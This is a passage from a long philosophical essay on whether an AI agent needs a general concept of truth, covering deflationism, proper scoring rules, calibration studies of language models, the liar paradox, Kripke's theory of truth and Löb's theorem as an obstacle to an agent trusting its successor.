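Horwich replied that the explanation uses only the schema. Suppose a robot docks because it wants a full battery and believes that docking will fill it. If its belief is true, then by the schema docking will fill the battery, so the robot gets what it wants. Here we use "true" only to derive a fact about docking. To explain why agents with true beliefs tend to succeed in general, we need many explanations like this one, and "true" lets us state them all together.

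In the 1980s Hartry Field took seriously the idea that explaining people's success requires a substantial notion of truth conditions, but by 1994 he was defending deflationism. He gave the example of a pilot who regularly lands her plane safely. We explain this by saying that she has many true beliefs about things like her airspeed, her altitude and which runway is in use. Field argued that "true" here saves us from listing the beliefs, and a deflationist can accept that use of the word.

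Philip Kitcher argued in 2002 that correspondence is part of a deeper explanation that deflationists leave out. The robot that uses a map to get around its flat suggests what that explanation could be. Because the links on the map match the doors between the rooms, any path along the links corresponds to a route through the doors. This explains why the robot can reach every room, and the same explanation works for a robot in any other building. Explaining each trip separately would miss what the explanations have in common.

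Kitcher seems to be right that there is a common explanation, but it uses the relation between nodes and rooms and doesn't mention truth. A deflationist about "true" could accept the explanation and treat that relation as a separate subject. However, Horwich wants to deflate reference too, which looks harder to do if reference explains why maps work. An agent that wanted to understand its own success might therefore need an idea of representation as well as a word for generalising about its claims.

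### A well-supported belief can be false

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright argued that the schema prevents us from equating truth with warrant (having good enough grounds to assert something). The AI could perhaps manage with the idea of a well-supported belief, but if he is correct, that idea is not the same as truth.

Let p be "there is a book in the parcel". His argument runs as follows:

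1. "p" is true if and only if p.
2. So "p" is not true if and only if not-p.
3. By the schema for the negation, "not-p" is true if and only if not-p.
4. So "not-p" is true if and only if "p" is not true.

If a statement isn't true, its negation is true, but an agent can lack warrant to assert either one. Suppose a robot asserts only what it is at least 95% sure of, and thinks it 50% likely that a parcel contains a book. It has no warrant to assert that the parcel contains a book, and none to assert that it doesn't.

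Wright thought that this made deflationism unstable. When we aim to assert only what is true, we do the same things as when we aim to assert only what is warranted, since we have no other way to pursue truth. But a claim can be warranted without being true, so he concluded that truth must be a separate standard and not just a device for endorsing claims. Deflationists can reply that they never identified truth with warrant and that the difference follows from their own schema. On their view, the robot should assert that there is a book in the parcel only if there is one, and similarly for other claims, and "true" is just a way to state all these standards at once.

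The deflationists' reply seems good, but Wright's argument still matters for the AI. Even a deflationary notion of truth lets the AI recognize that a well-supported belief can be false, or that one of two unsupported claims must be true. It could not learn either from a record of how well supported each belief is.

### Speakers who never contradict each other

An agent that communicates may have a further use for a general concept of truth, as Huw Price argued in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003). Richard Rorty had denied that aiming at truth makes any practical difference beyond aiming at justification, and Price set out to describe the difference.

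Price distinguished three standards for assertion. Speakers should believe what they assert, they should have good grounds for it, and what they assert should be so. Someone who is sincere and has excellent grounds can still fail to meet the third standard. Price imagined speakers who recognise only the first two. If two of them disagree, and both are sincere and have good grounds, neither has done anything wrong by their standards, and they have no more reason to argue than two diners who order different dishes.

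Suppose one robot reports that a corridor is blocked and another reports that it is clear. Both are sincere, and both have good grounds in their own sensor readings. If, like Price's speakers, they recognise only those two standards, they have no reason to resolve the disagreement. If they also recognise the third standard, truth, at least one of them has made a mistake, and they have a reason to compare their evidence, which is the friction in Price's title.

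Price thought that speakers could have a word governed only by the schema "'p' is true if and only if p" and still not treat a disagreement as a sign that someone is at fault. Suppose one robot reports that a corridor is clear and another reports that it is blocked. If the first replied "that's not true", it would only be reporting again that the corridor is clear. In Price's view, what matters is that speakers *take* there to be a standard that one of them has failed to meet, so he didn't infer that truth has a hidden nature.

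*Truth's dialectical role* (2024) draws on Robert Brandom's analysis of assertion to argue that speakers use the concept of truth to acknowledge or reject one another's authority, rather than to express approval or disapproval. If this account is right, Price's main argument against deflationism fails.

For machines, there may also be a way to get the benefit without the standard. Suppose the first robot's sensor is right 90% of the time and the second's 80%, their errors are independent, and a blocked corridor was as likely as a clear one to begin with. A central computer could combine the two reports. The probability that the corridor is blocked is then

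(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%.

The robots would resolve their disagreement without criticising each other. But this works only because an engineer has already decided to treat the reports as conflicting evidence about one corridor. Robots that had to work out for themselves which disagreements to pursue would be more like Price's speakers.

### Pooling information

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams argued that people living in groups can benefit from pooling information, because people in different places see different things. Someone on a hill, for example, may see a fire that nobody in the valley can see. Williams thought people need two virtues for this pooling to work. Accuracy is taking enough trouble to get things right, and Sincerity is saying what one believes.

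Each person can be tempted to use the pool without contributing honestly to it. A hunter who finds good game may prefer to keep quiet about where it is. Williams therefore argued that it isn't enough for a group's members to see that these virtues are useful, and that people have to value them for their own sake.

Machines that share information face some of the same problems, but engineers can sometimes solve them by design. A thermometer, for example, contributes accurate readings to a network without valuing accuracy. The receiver has more need of a concept of truth. If a robot gets reports about fires, doors and deliveries from the same source, it helps to know how often that source is right. The robot can work out that 45 of the last 50 reports were true only if it has some way to count a report as true whatever the report is about. A deflationary notion of truth is enough for this too.

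### What a deflationary notion leaves out

Most of Yudkowsky's case still holds if "true" is only a device for generalising. With this deflationary notion, the AI can state all three of his rules, compare its methods by how many true beliefs they produce, and think that some of what it stored before the journey is now false. If a general concept of truth is one that applies to any belief on any subject, this notion qualifies, even though it includes no theory of how beliefs match the world.

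Suppose an agent finds a map in an unfamiliar notation and is deciding whether to pay for a translation. It would be useful to think that the map is probably accurate, but a rule that turns "claim 17 on the map is true" into claim 17 doesn't help an agent that can't read claim 17. Horwich's version of the rule does better here, because the agent can think that whatever proposition claim 17 expresses is true. But the agent then needs some idea of what it is for a mark on a map to express a proposition.

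The AI would also need more to understand *why* looking works. Yudkowsky explains how someone learns that a shoelace is untied. Sunlight bounces off the shoelace into the eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule and starts a signal to the brain. A deflationist can accept every step, since the explanation doesn't use the concept of truth. But the general lesson is that beliefs are more likely to be accurate if they depend on the things they are about. This again raises the question of how beliefs represent things, which the schema doesn't answer.

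An AI without a general concept of truth could still discover, by counting, that people who go out and look draw more accurate maps. But given a new instrument, such as a radar that sees through walls, it would have to start counting again. An AI with the concept could ask whether the radar's readings depend on the walls and rooms it is supposed to map, and so have some idea, before the first trial, of whether to trust it.

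## How could a concept of truth carry lessons from one domain to another?

An AI that has some idea of why looking works can make a reasonable guess about a new radar. But it may face a bigger change than a new instrument. A robot that has only worked indoors might have to start looking after a garden, where most of what it knows about fridges is useless. It could still draw on some of its existing beliefs, such as those about the weather, and on anything it has learned about which ways of forming beliefs tend to get things right.

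### Beliefs for goals the agent doesn't have yet

How accurate a belief needs to be depends on what the agent uses it for. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. She does best to take it if she thinks the probability of rain is above 40%, so she makes the same choice at 45% confidence as at 95%.

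But Alice may also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic or buy baseball tickets, and these decisions may have different cutoffs. If she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, she has a reason to want her confidence to be as accurate as possible.

A simple bet shows how strong this reason is. Suppose a robot will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The price t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the robot's confidence in rain is p, it expects the ticket to pay p on average, so it buys whenever t is below p.

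- If it rains, the robot would have gained 1 − t by buying, whatever the price. It misses this gain when t is above p, so its average loss is ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2.
- If it stays dry, the robot should not have bought at any price. It wastes t when t is below p, so its average loss is ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2.

The Brier score, a common measure of how inaccurate a forecast was, is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. So the robot's average loss is half its Brier score.

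At a price of 0.5, a robot with a confidence of 0.6 does exactly as well as one with a confidence of 0.9, since both buy the ticket. Averaged over all prices, they do quite differently:

| Confidence in rain | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Average loss if it rains on 90% of such days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

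The last column is lowest for the robot whose confidence matches how often it rains. The robot that is certain of rain does best on wet days but pays too much for tickets on dry ones.

### Schervish's theorem

The prices don't have to be equally likely. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, found a general way to compare forecasters that covers every simple choice between two options. Any such choice has a cutoff, like Alice's 40%, which plays the part of the price. Let m(t) be how much decisions with cutoff t matter, that is, how likely they are to come up multiplied by how much is at stake. In Levinstein's statement of the theorem, the expected losses are

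∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) m(t) dt if the event happens, and ∫₀ᵖ t m(t) dt if it doesn't.

For any choice of m, these two losses form a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that an agent with confidence p never expects to do better by acting on a number other than p. If m is above zero almost everywhere, the rule is *strictly* proper, meaning that the agent expects to do worse with any other number. Conversely, every proper scoring rule (apart from some uninteresting ones) comes from some choice of m.

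A constant m gives a multiple of the Brier score. If m(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the loss when the event happens is −ln p, which is the logarithmic score. This gives much more weight to decisions with cutoffs near 0 or 1. Levinstein thinks this weighting is roughly right for his belief about whether his house will burn down, because he would pay a lot more for insurance if the probability were 1% than if it were 0.01%. But the fit isn't perfect, since he would act the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million.

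Levinstein uses the theorem to argue that an agent who might face a decision with any cutoff has a practical reason to use a strictly proper measure of accuracy. This addresses a gap in the arguments of philosophers such as James Joyce, who say that rational agents should obey the laws of probability because they will then be more accurate. Those arguments need strictly proper measures, but it is hard to say why no others are legitimate. One alternative is to add up how far each belief is from the truth, but this can favour the wrong beliefs. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent with a confidence of 1/3 in each colour is off by 4/3 in total, whichever ball comes out. An agent with a confidence of zero in all three is off by only 1, though it is absurd to be certain that the ball will have none of the three colours.

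This is a more careful version of William James's idea that true beliefs are the useful ones. A very inaccurate belief can be useful for one decision, but usefulness averaged over enough decisions measures accuracy. It doesn't follow that truth *is* usefulness, because the losses already depend on whether it rained.

The theorem also doesn't make accuracy fully independent of goals. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice thinks her team has a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her confidence to 75% or 25%, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result for certain and an 80% chance of learning nothing. By the Brier score she should find out who is pitching (an expected loss of 0.1875 against 0.2), but by the logarithmic score she should take the gamble (about 0.55 against 0.56). So even an agent whose only goal is accuracy may need some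 idea of which decisions are likely. It can ignore them in easy cases, such as choosing between a poll of 5,000 people and an equally well-run poll of 50.

The theorem also gives no reason to be accurate about things that will never affect a decision, such as Levinstein's example of whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. Similarly, using perception for many tasks gives an agent no reason to perceive accurately what affects none of them.

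An agent can benefit from all this without a concept of truth. The robot that buys tickets needs only its confidence in rain, and its designers can train it with the Brier score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies Schervish's theorem to AI agents that forecast whether they will complete a task. An overconfident agent may wait too long before handing the task to a human, so its designers can choose an m that penalises overconfidence more heavily, and the agent doesn't have to know they did. An agent would have more use for a concept of truth if it had to decide for itself what to learn before it knew its goals.

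### What nine domains can teach about a tenth

The concept seems more important for lessons about methods. Suppose a household robot has worked in nine domains, including doors, batteries and food. In each one it got some beliefs by looking and others from old notes. It keeps a record like this:

| Domain | Source of the belief | Belief | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Old notes | The cellar is locked | No |
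| Batteries | Fresh observation | The drill is fully charged | Yes |
| Food | Old notes | There are six eggs | No |

Over all nine domains, beliefs from fresh observation were right 95% of the time and beliefs from old notes 70% of the time.

The robot now starts work in the garden. The right action there gains 1 and the wrong one costs 4, for example because it waters a plant that can't stand water. The robot has old notes about the garden, and it can check any of them by looking, at a cost of 0.2. If the new domain is like the others, the average results are:

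- Acting on the notes: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5
- Checking first: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.55

The robot should therefore check first, and it can work this out before touching any plants. If it could not check, it should leave the garden alone, because with these payoffs a belief is worth acting on only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

The lesson depends on the last column of the record. An open cellar and a missing egg have nothing obvious in common except that the robot's belief was wrong both times. A robot without a variable for whether its beliefs were wrong could keep one statistic about doors and another about eggs, but neither would apply to plants. It would have to learn about garden notes from scratch, and each time it acted on one it would do 1.05 worse on average than a robot that checked, which would put it about 21 behind after 20 plants.

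A deflationary notion of truth is enough to fill in the column, and even a pluralist about truth could use one column for every subject.

But the average may hide differences between domains. Suppose six of the nine domains concern things that rarely change, such as walls, and the notes were right 97% of the time in each of them. In the other three, things change constantly, and the notes were right only 16% of the time. The overall figure is still 70%, since (6 × 97 + 3 × 16)/9 = 70. If the tenth domain concerns walls, acting on the notes gains 0.97 − 0.03 × 4 = 0.85, which is better than checking. So the robot can do better still if it understands that its notes go wrong because the world changes after they are written.

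### Would a general error signal be enough?

A sceptic can reply that the robot doesn't need to represent anything as right or wrong. It could predict a reading from each belief, compare the prediction with the actual reading, and keep an average of the mismatches for each source. It could count mismatches equally easily for doors, eggs and plants. The robot would then learn the same lesson from prediction error alone. It would find that notes lead to a mismatch 30% of the time and observations 5% of the time, and would decide to check the garden.

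Some philosophers think simple minds work much like this. Proust (2019) describes "procedural" metacognition, in which creatures pursue informational goals and monitor them reliably without representing their own mental states as mental states.

The sceptic is right about the example, provided that the robot gets accurate readings for all its beliefs. If the readings can be wrong, the two approaches give different results. Suppose the notes are right 90% of the time about some yes-or-no question, the robot's camera is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

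0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time. A robot that counts mismatches will treat the notes as 74% reliable and refuse to act on them, because it expects to lose 0.74 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.3. In fact it would gain 0.5 on average by acting on them. Many of the mismatches are the camera's fault.

A robot that distinguishes "the note was right" from "the note agreed with the camera" can correct for this, even if it doesn't know how good the camera is. It needs a third source, such as a scale. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be how often the three sources are right, and let a₁₂ be how often the first two agree. If all their errors are independent, then

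2a₁₂ − 1 = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1),

and similarly for the other pairs. These three equations together give

(2r₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the notes agree with the camera 74% of the time and with the scale 66% of the time, and the camera and scale agree 62% of the time. The right side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If each source is right more than half the time, 2r₁ − 1 must be 0.8, so the robot can work out that the notes are right 90% of the time without comparing them directly with the facts.

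Like any check of one sensor against another, this method fails if the sources share a fault. If a scanner misreads certain labels, and the robot uses it both to write its notes and to check them, there will be no mismatches. Even a robot with a concept of truth can't detect the fault from those readings, but it can consider that the notes and the scanner might both be wrong even though they agree, and borrow a different scanner to check.

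Some claims are never checked. Suppose a robot has a note that a parcel it posted last week contained no batteries, and it has to decide whether to warn the courier. It can't check this note, so it will never find a mismatch to count. It could assume that unchecked notes are wrong as often as checked ones, but it may have checked only the notes that looked doubtful. To ask whether the unchecked notes are more reliable, it has to think of a note as being wrong even if nobody ever finds out.

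Prediction error can also be high when the agent's beliefs are correct. A robot that knows a coin is fair will still guess about half the tosses wrong.

The sceptic could improve the error signal by adding a hidden variable for what a perfect sensor would have shown. That would deal with most of these cases, but the variable would do the same job as the column for "right". It would apply to any belief on any subject and could differ from every reading the robot gets, so it seems fair to call it a simple concept of truth. An agent can probably do without it if its sensors are good and all its beliefs get tested.

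### The metacognitive loop

Researchers built machines that monitor their own failures long before today's language models. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis proposed a "metacognitive loop" to make AI systems less brittle. They mention a driverless vehicle in a robot race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. If it had expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't moving, it could at least have tried something else.

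The loop has three steps: the system notes an anomaly, assesses it, and guides a response into place. An anomaly is usually a contradiction between what the system expected and what it observed. For example, someone who expects to meet a friend at noon but can't see them at 12:01 may respond by phoning. If the system doesn't recognise the type of anomaly, it can ask for help, try things at random, or give up and do something else.

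Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea on a reinforcement learner in a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 steps, when the learner had found a good policy, they abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 different changes, ran each 20 times, and compared the average reward after the change with the best that was possible:

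| Learner | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Standard, with no loop | 0.530 |
| Starts again after three unexpected rewards | 0.545 |
| Also watches for delays and falling average reward | 0.546 |
| Explores more for a while, then gradually less | 0.526 |
| Chooses between exploring and starting again, depending on how serious the change seems | 0.567 |

The learner that always started again did much better than the standard one when rewards of 10 and −10 swapped places. It did slightly worse after small changes, such as a swap of 19 and 21, because it threw away a policy that was still good.

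These results support the sceptic, if anything. The learners compared rewards with expected rewards and didn't need the idea of a false belief. They also carried no lesson from one domain to another. Anderson and Perlis describe loops in robot navigation and in a program that takes spoken-style commands about trains, but the researchers, not the systems, saw that the same design might work in both.

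The train program comes closer to representing how its representations relate to the world. If a user said "Send the Boston train to New York", and then "No, send the Boston train to New York", an earlier program would send the same train again. The improved program detected the contradiction, inferred that it might have misidentified the train the user meant, and chose another. A later version stored a word's spelling separately from what the word refers to, so it could represent "Metro" as a word whose meaning was unknown to it.

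Anderson and Perlis also imagined a Mars rover that classifies nearly every rock as "unknown". It tests itself on rocks it already knows and gets them all right, so it suspects that its categories don't suit Mars. It could apply the same suspicion to any set of categories. They admitted that such a robot was beyond the technology of the time. More recent work on reinforcement learning has continued with the simpler kind of monitoring. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026), for example, a learner trusts its own learning less when it becomes unstable, and gradually regains that trust as it recovers.

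### Does calibration carry over?

Language models allow a more direct test, because they answer questions in many domains and can attach a confidence level to each answer. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

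A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

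In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained two models to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how consistent the answers were. They then calculated how often answers with that level of consistency were correct, and trained the models to give that figure as their confidence. On new school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.76, though it didn't get more answers right.

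The models also improved in domains outside their training, such as medicine and law, but by less. Training a model to state its confidence in one answer didn't reliably make it better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to get right, or vice versa. If the models had learned a single notion of being right, it would probably have helped with both tasks. Training on both together gave broader gains.

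Calibration can carry over well between similar domains. A method in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) learned from one set of factual questions, and its confidence was nearly as accurate on two others. But sometimes transfer works in only one direction. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction learned on school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder version of them, but a correction learned on the harder version generally made calibration worse on the originals.

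The evidence for transfer between very different domains is mixed. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both report that confidence training on mathematics carries over to factual questions, although *CALIBER* adds that calibration outside the training domain "remains challenging". In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), models learned to state confidence from their measured success rates at using tools. The paper calls this a "meta-skill". It reduced their calibration error on science questions by 40%, to 0.358, so their confidence was still off by about 36 percentage points on average. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for information about confidence inside the models and found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

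Calibration can also improve in a new domain while discrimination gets worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one kind of training reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but discrimination fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Those models may have learned mainly to be less confident about everything. That lesson is useful for an overconfident model, but a robot that learned it would distrust all its beliefs equally, instead of distrusting its notes in particular.

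*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports the result most like the nine-domain example. Its calibrators predict whether AI agents will succeed at tasks with many steps, and they transferred best between tasks that required similar kinds of thinking. But a calibrator trained on a wide range of domains had an error of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks that weren't in its training data, which was lower than the errors of 0.142 to 0.169 for calibrators trained directly on GAIA.

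In all these experiments, researchers decided which answers were right, either themselves or by using answer keys, so they filled in the column that the household robot had to fill in for itself. The models may have learned to recognise something simpler than truth that often goes with it, such as how hard a question is. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives some support to this idea. A model trained on the past successes and failures of many models predicted the other models' correctness as well as its own, so it doesn't seem to have relied on special knowledge of its own beliefs.

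Consistency is another candidate, and it has the same weakness as the scanner that checks its own notes. If a model has learned a common misconception and so gives the same wrong answer every time, training like Steyvers and colleagues' would make it confident in that answer. A closer test of the robot's lesson would let a model learn in nine domains that one of its sources is often wrong, then check whether it is less confident in that source's claims in a tenth, even when they match everything else it has read.

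## Can an agent apply a concept of truth to all its own beliefs without contradiction?

The household robot recorded whether each of its beliefs had been right. It could also form beliefs about this record, such as "most of my old notes are false", and a fully general concept of truth should apply to those beliefs too. But a concept of truth that applies to all of an agent's beliefs, including those about truth, can lead to contradictions. Logicians have found several ways to avoid these contradictions, all of which have drawbacks.

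### The liar

Suppose the robot stores its beliefs as numbered sentences, and sentence 40 reads "Sentence 40 is not true". If sentence 40 is true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is not true. If it is not true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. Philosophers call this the liar sentence.

Forbidding sentences that refer to themselves would not help much, as the logician Saul Kripke explained in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975). Some self-reference is harmless. If the sentence "Jack is short" is given the name "Jack", it is about itself and true. Ordinary sentences can also become paradoxical by accident. Suppose Jones's only assertion about the Watergate scandal is that most of what President Nixon says about it is false. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and exactly half of Nixon's other statements about it are true. Then Jones is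 right if and only if he is wrong. Jones's words alone don't reveal the paradox, since they would be true or false in the normal way if Nixon had said something else. Kripke concluded that no test of a sentence's form or meaning could identify the paradoxical ones.

Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference I*, argues that a robot that makes mistakes needs to think about truth, even though it could avoid the danger of contradiction by never doing so. Some programs of the time concluded that Tweety the bird could fly, then deleted this conclusion on learning that she couldn't. Such a program keeps no record of its error, so it can't reason about the error. A robot that remembers having believed something false can conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false and may well still be false, a conclusion that applies "true" to all its beliefs at once.

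### Tarski's theorem

The reasoning about sentence 40 relied on Tarski's schema, by which "p" is true if and only if p. Tarski proved that no consistent system with ordinary logic can accept every instance of this schema for its own sentences, if it can also describe those sentences and substitute one expression into another. The proof builds a liar out of substitution alone:

1. For any phrase x with a blank in it, let d(x) be the sentence we get by filling the blank with the quotation of x.
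2. Let R be the phrase "d(___) is not true".
3. Fill the blank in R with R's own quotation. The result is "d('R') is not true". Call this sentence L.
4. By the definition of d, d('R') is L itself. So L holds if and only if L is not true.
5. By the schema, L is true if and only if L holds. So L is true if and only if it is not true.

Kurt Gödel had shown that elementary arithmetic is enough for this kind of substitution, because numbers can serve as codes for sentences. A robot that can do arithmetic therefore has to give up either some instances of the schema or part of ordinary logic.

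### A hierarchy of languages

Tarski solved this with a series of languages. The lowest doesn't mention truth. The next has a predicate "true₁" for the sentences of the lowest, the one after that has "true₂" for the sentences of the first two, and so on. Sentence 40 becomes "Sentence 40 is not true₁". Since it mentions truth, it isn't in the lowest language, so it is not true₁. It is therefore true₂, and there is no contradiction.

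Speakers would have to choose a level in advance, and sometimes no choice works. Kripke imagines Nixon's former counsel, John Dean, saying that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, while Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so each remark would need a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said any other true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false too, then Dean's remark is true.

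Perlis points out that a hierarchy also can't express "John has a false belief" in a single sentence if we don't know the level of the belief. We could use an infinite list of sentences, one for each level, but nobody could ask a robot about all of them. "Some of what I stored before the journey is now false" has the same problem, and expressing thoughts like this was a main reason for wanting a general concept of truth.

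### Filling in truth step by step

Kripke proposed a single truth predicate that starts out blank. Suppose the milk is cold and the robot has this list of sentences:

1. The milk is cold.
2. Sentence 1 is not true.
3. Sentence 2 is not true.
4. Every sentence on this list is true.
5. Sentence 5 is not true.
6. Sentence 6 is true.

We go through the list repeatedly. On each pass, "sentence X is true" gets the value X had after the previous pass. "Not" reverses a value but leaves a blank unchanged. An "every" sentence is false as soon as one of its instances is false, and true only when all are true.

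| Sentence | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Later passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | – | False | False | False |
| 3 | – | – | True | True |
| 4 | – | – | False | False |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | – |

The first pass settles only sentence 1, which doesn't mention truth. That result makes sentence 2 false on the second pass. Sentence 2's falsity then makes sentence 3 true and sentence 4 false on the third pass. Later passes change nothing.

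Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this way. Sentence 4 is grounded even though it is partly about itself. The liar, sentence 5, never gets a value. Neither does sentence 6, though we could call it either true or false without contradicting ourselves.

Once a sentence has a value, later passes never remove or change it, so the process must eventually stop, although a richer language may need infinitely many passes. When it stops, "X is true" always has the same value as X, or both are blank. The robot doesn't have to choose a level for anything it thinks, and the method gives the right result for the dispute between Dean and Nixon.

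However, the robot can't record that the liar is not true, because "Sentence 5 is not true" is itself the liar and has no truth value. We can see that it isn't true, but only by using another language. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us". *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein 2011) describes circumstances in which a language can at least classify its own sentences as ungrounded.

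Blanks can also spread to general claims. Sentence 5 leaves even a trivial-sounding claim like "Every sentence on this list is either true or not true" without a value. A robot with one liar sentence in its memory would therefore lose some of the generalisations that the concept of truth was meant to provide. According to Jiang (2025), Kripke's construction is still one of the two dominant approaches. The other is the revision theory, in which the liar's value switches between true and false forever.

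### Robots that store beliefs as sentences

Some AI researchers looked for a notion of truth that a machine could use in practice. Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, treated a robot's beliefs as sentences in its memory and included Tarski's schema among its rules. He thought a machine only as intelligent as ordinary people didn't need a solution to the liar paradox, because people can't solve it either and still use the schema. But he also thought the machine's builders should be able to explain how it could use the schema without a solution and not run into trouble.

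His explanation is that we can always choose which sentences count as true so that the schema holds for every grounded sentence, and that ungrounded sentences are rare. He illustrates ungrounded sentences with an example adapted from Kripke, in which Joe Smith sees a distant road sign and remarks that the statement on it is true. The sign turns out to read "The utterance of Joe Smith at noon on July 1, 1982 is false".

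That explains why people get by, but it seems less reassuring for a machine that uses ordinary logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction. If the robot has derived both L and not-L, it can infer "L or the house is on fire" from L, and then use not-L to conclude that the house is on fire. A single strange road sign could trigger this, and someone might put one up on purpose.

Perlis changed the schema instead. In his version, "A" is true if and only if A\*, where A\* is the result of replacing each "'B' is not true" in A with "'not-B' is true". The change doesn't affect "snow is white". The sentence "'1 = 2' is not true" is true if and only if "1 ≠ 2" is true, as we would want. Perlis proved that any consistent theory stays consistent when we add this schema, and ordinary logic still applies.

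The liar sentence, L, is now true if and only if not-L is true, and in Perlis's construction neither is. The robot can therefore accept that L is not true. Since this is what L states, the robot then accepts L while denying that L is true. Perlis considers this a minor drawback, because "true" now means roughly "true and grounded".

He shows how the paradox could come up in conversation. Bill learns that John has been talking about him to Sue, a robot, and says that whatever John told her is a lie. John had told her that she could trust what Bill says. If Bill is right, John's remark is false, so Bill can't be trusted. If Bill is wrong, John's remark is true, so Bill is right. Sue could derive a contradiction from this with the original schema, but with Perlis's she concludes that neither remark is true and continues reasoning.

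### "Whatever I prove is true"

Even a robot that never comes across a liar may have reason to rely on the principle that whatever it proves is true. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may take some action only after verifying a sentence A. Suppose another agent has proved A, and the machine knows that this agent reasons correctly by the same rules. To conclude that A is true, the machine needs the principle "if A is provable, then A".

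Unfortunately, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the machine can have this principle only when it doesn't need it. Write □A for "the system can prove A". For any consistent system that can do elementary arithmetic and check its own proofs,

if the system proves □A → A, then it proves A.

The system can also prove this about itself, which logicians write as □(□A → A) → □A. The proof uses a relative of the liar, a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then A":

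1. Suppose C is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove □C. From C and □C it can prove A.
2. The system can go through step 1 itself, so it proves □C → □A.
3. By assumption, it also proves □A → A. So it proves □C → A.
4. But □C → A is equivalent to C, so the system has proved C.
5. It can therefore prove □C, and by step 3 it can prove A.

If a robot could prove that any proof that a bridge will hold would be right, it could prove that the bridge will hold without examining it. If it accepted the same principle about proofs of every sentence, it could prove everything, including that 0 = 1.

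The same difficulty affects theories of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if their agents can think about self-referential sentences, and proposes logics with weaker axioms. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, points out that people seem able to trust particular beliefs in advance. Someone who doesn't believe he has an elder brother might reasonably think, "If I believed I had an elder brother, I would have one." Löb's theorem rules this out if "believe" means "can prove". Perlis suggests that an agent's idea of its own beliefs should be looser than an exact description of how it proves things, which people don't have.

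### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to replace itself with a similar or better version faces a related problem, which *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a robot does only what it can prove is safe, and wants its successor to follow the same rule. It reasons that if its successor opens a valve, the successor must have proved that opening the valve is safe, so opening it is safe. The last step is □A → A again. The robot can take that step only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe, so it would have to work out all its successor's decisions in advance.

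A robot could prove that a successor with a weaker proof system was reliable, but each successor would need a weaker system than the last, so the robots would get worse with each generation. A single robot has the same trouble with its own later reasoning. In Weaver's example, a machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself would be astronomically long. The machine "cannot even trust itself", because it can't conclude A from the short proof.

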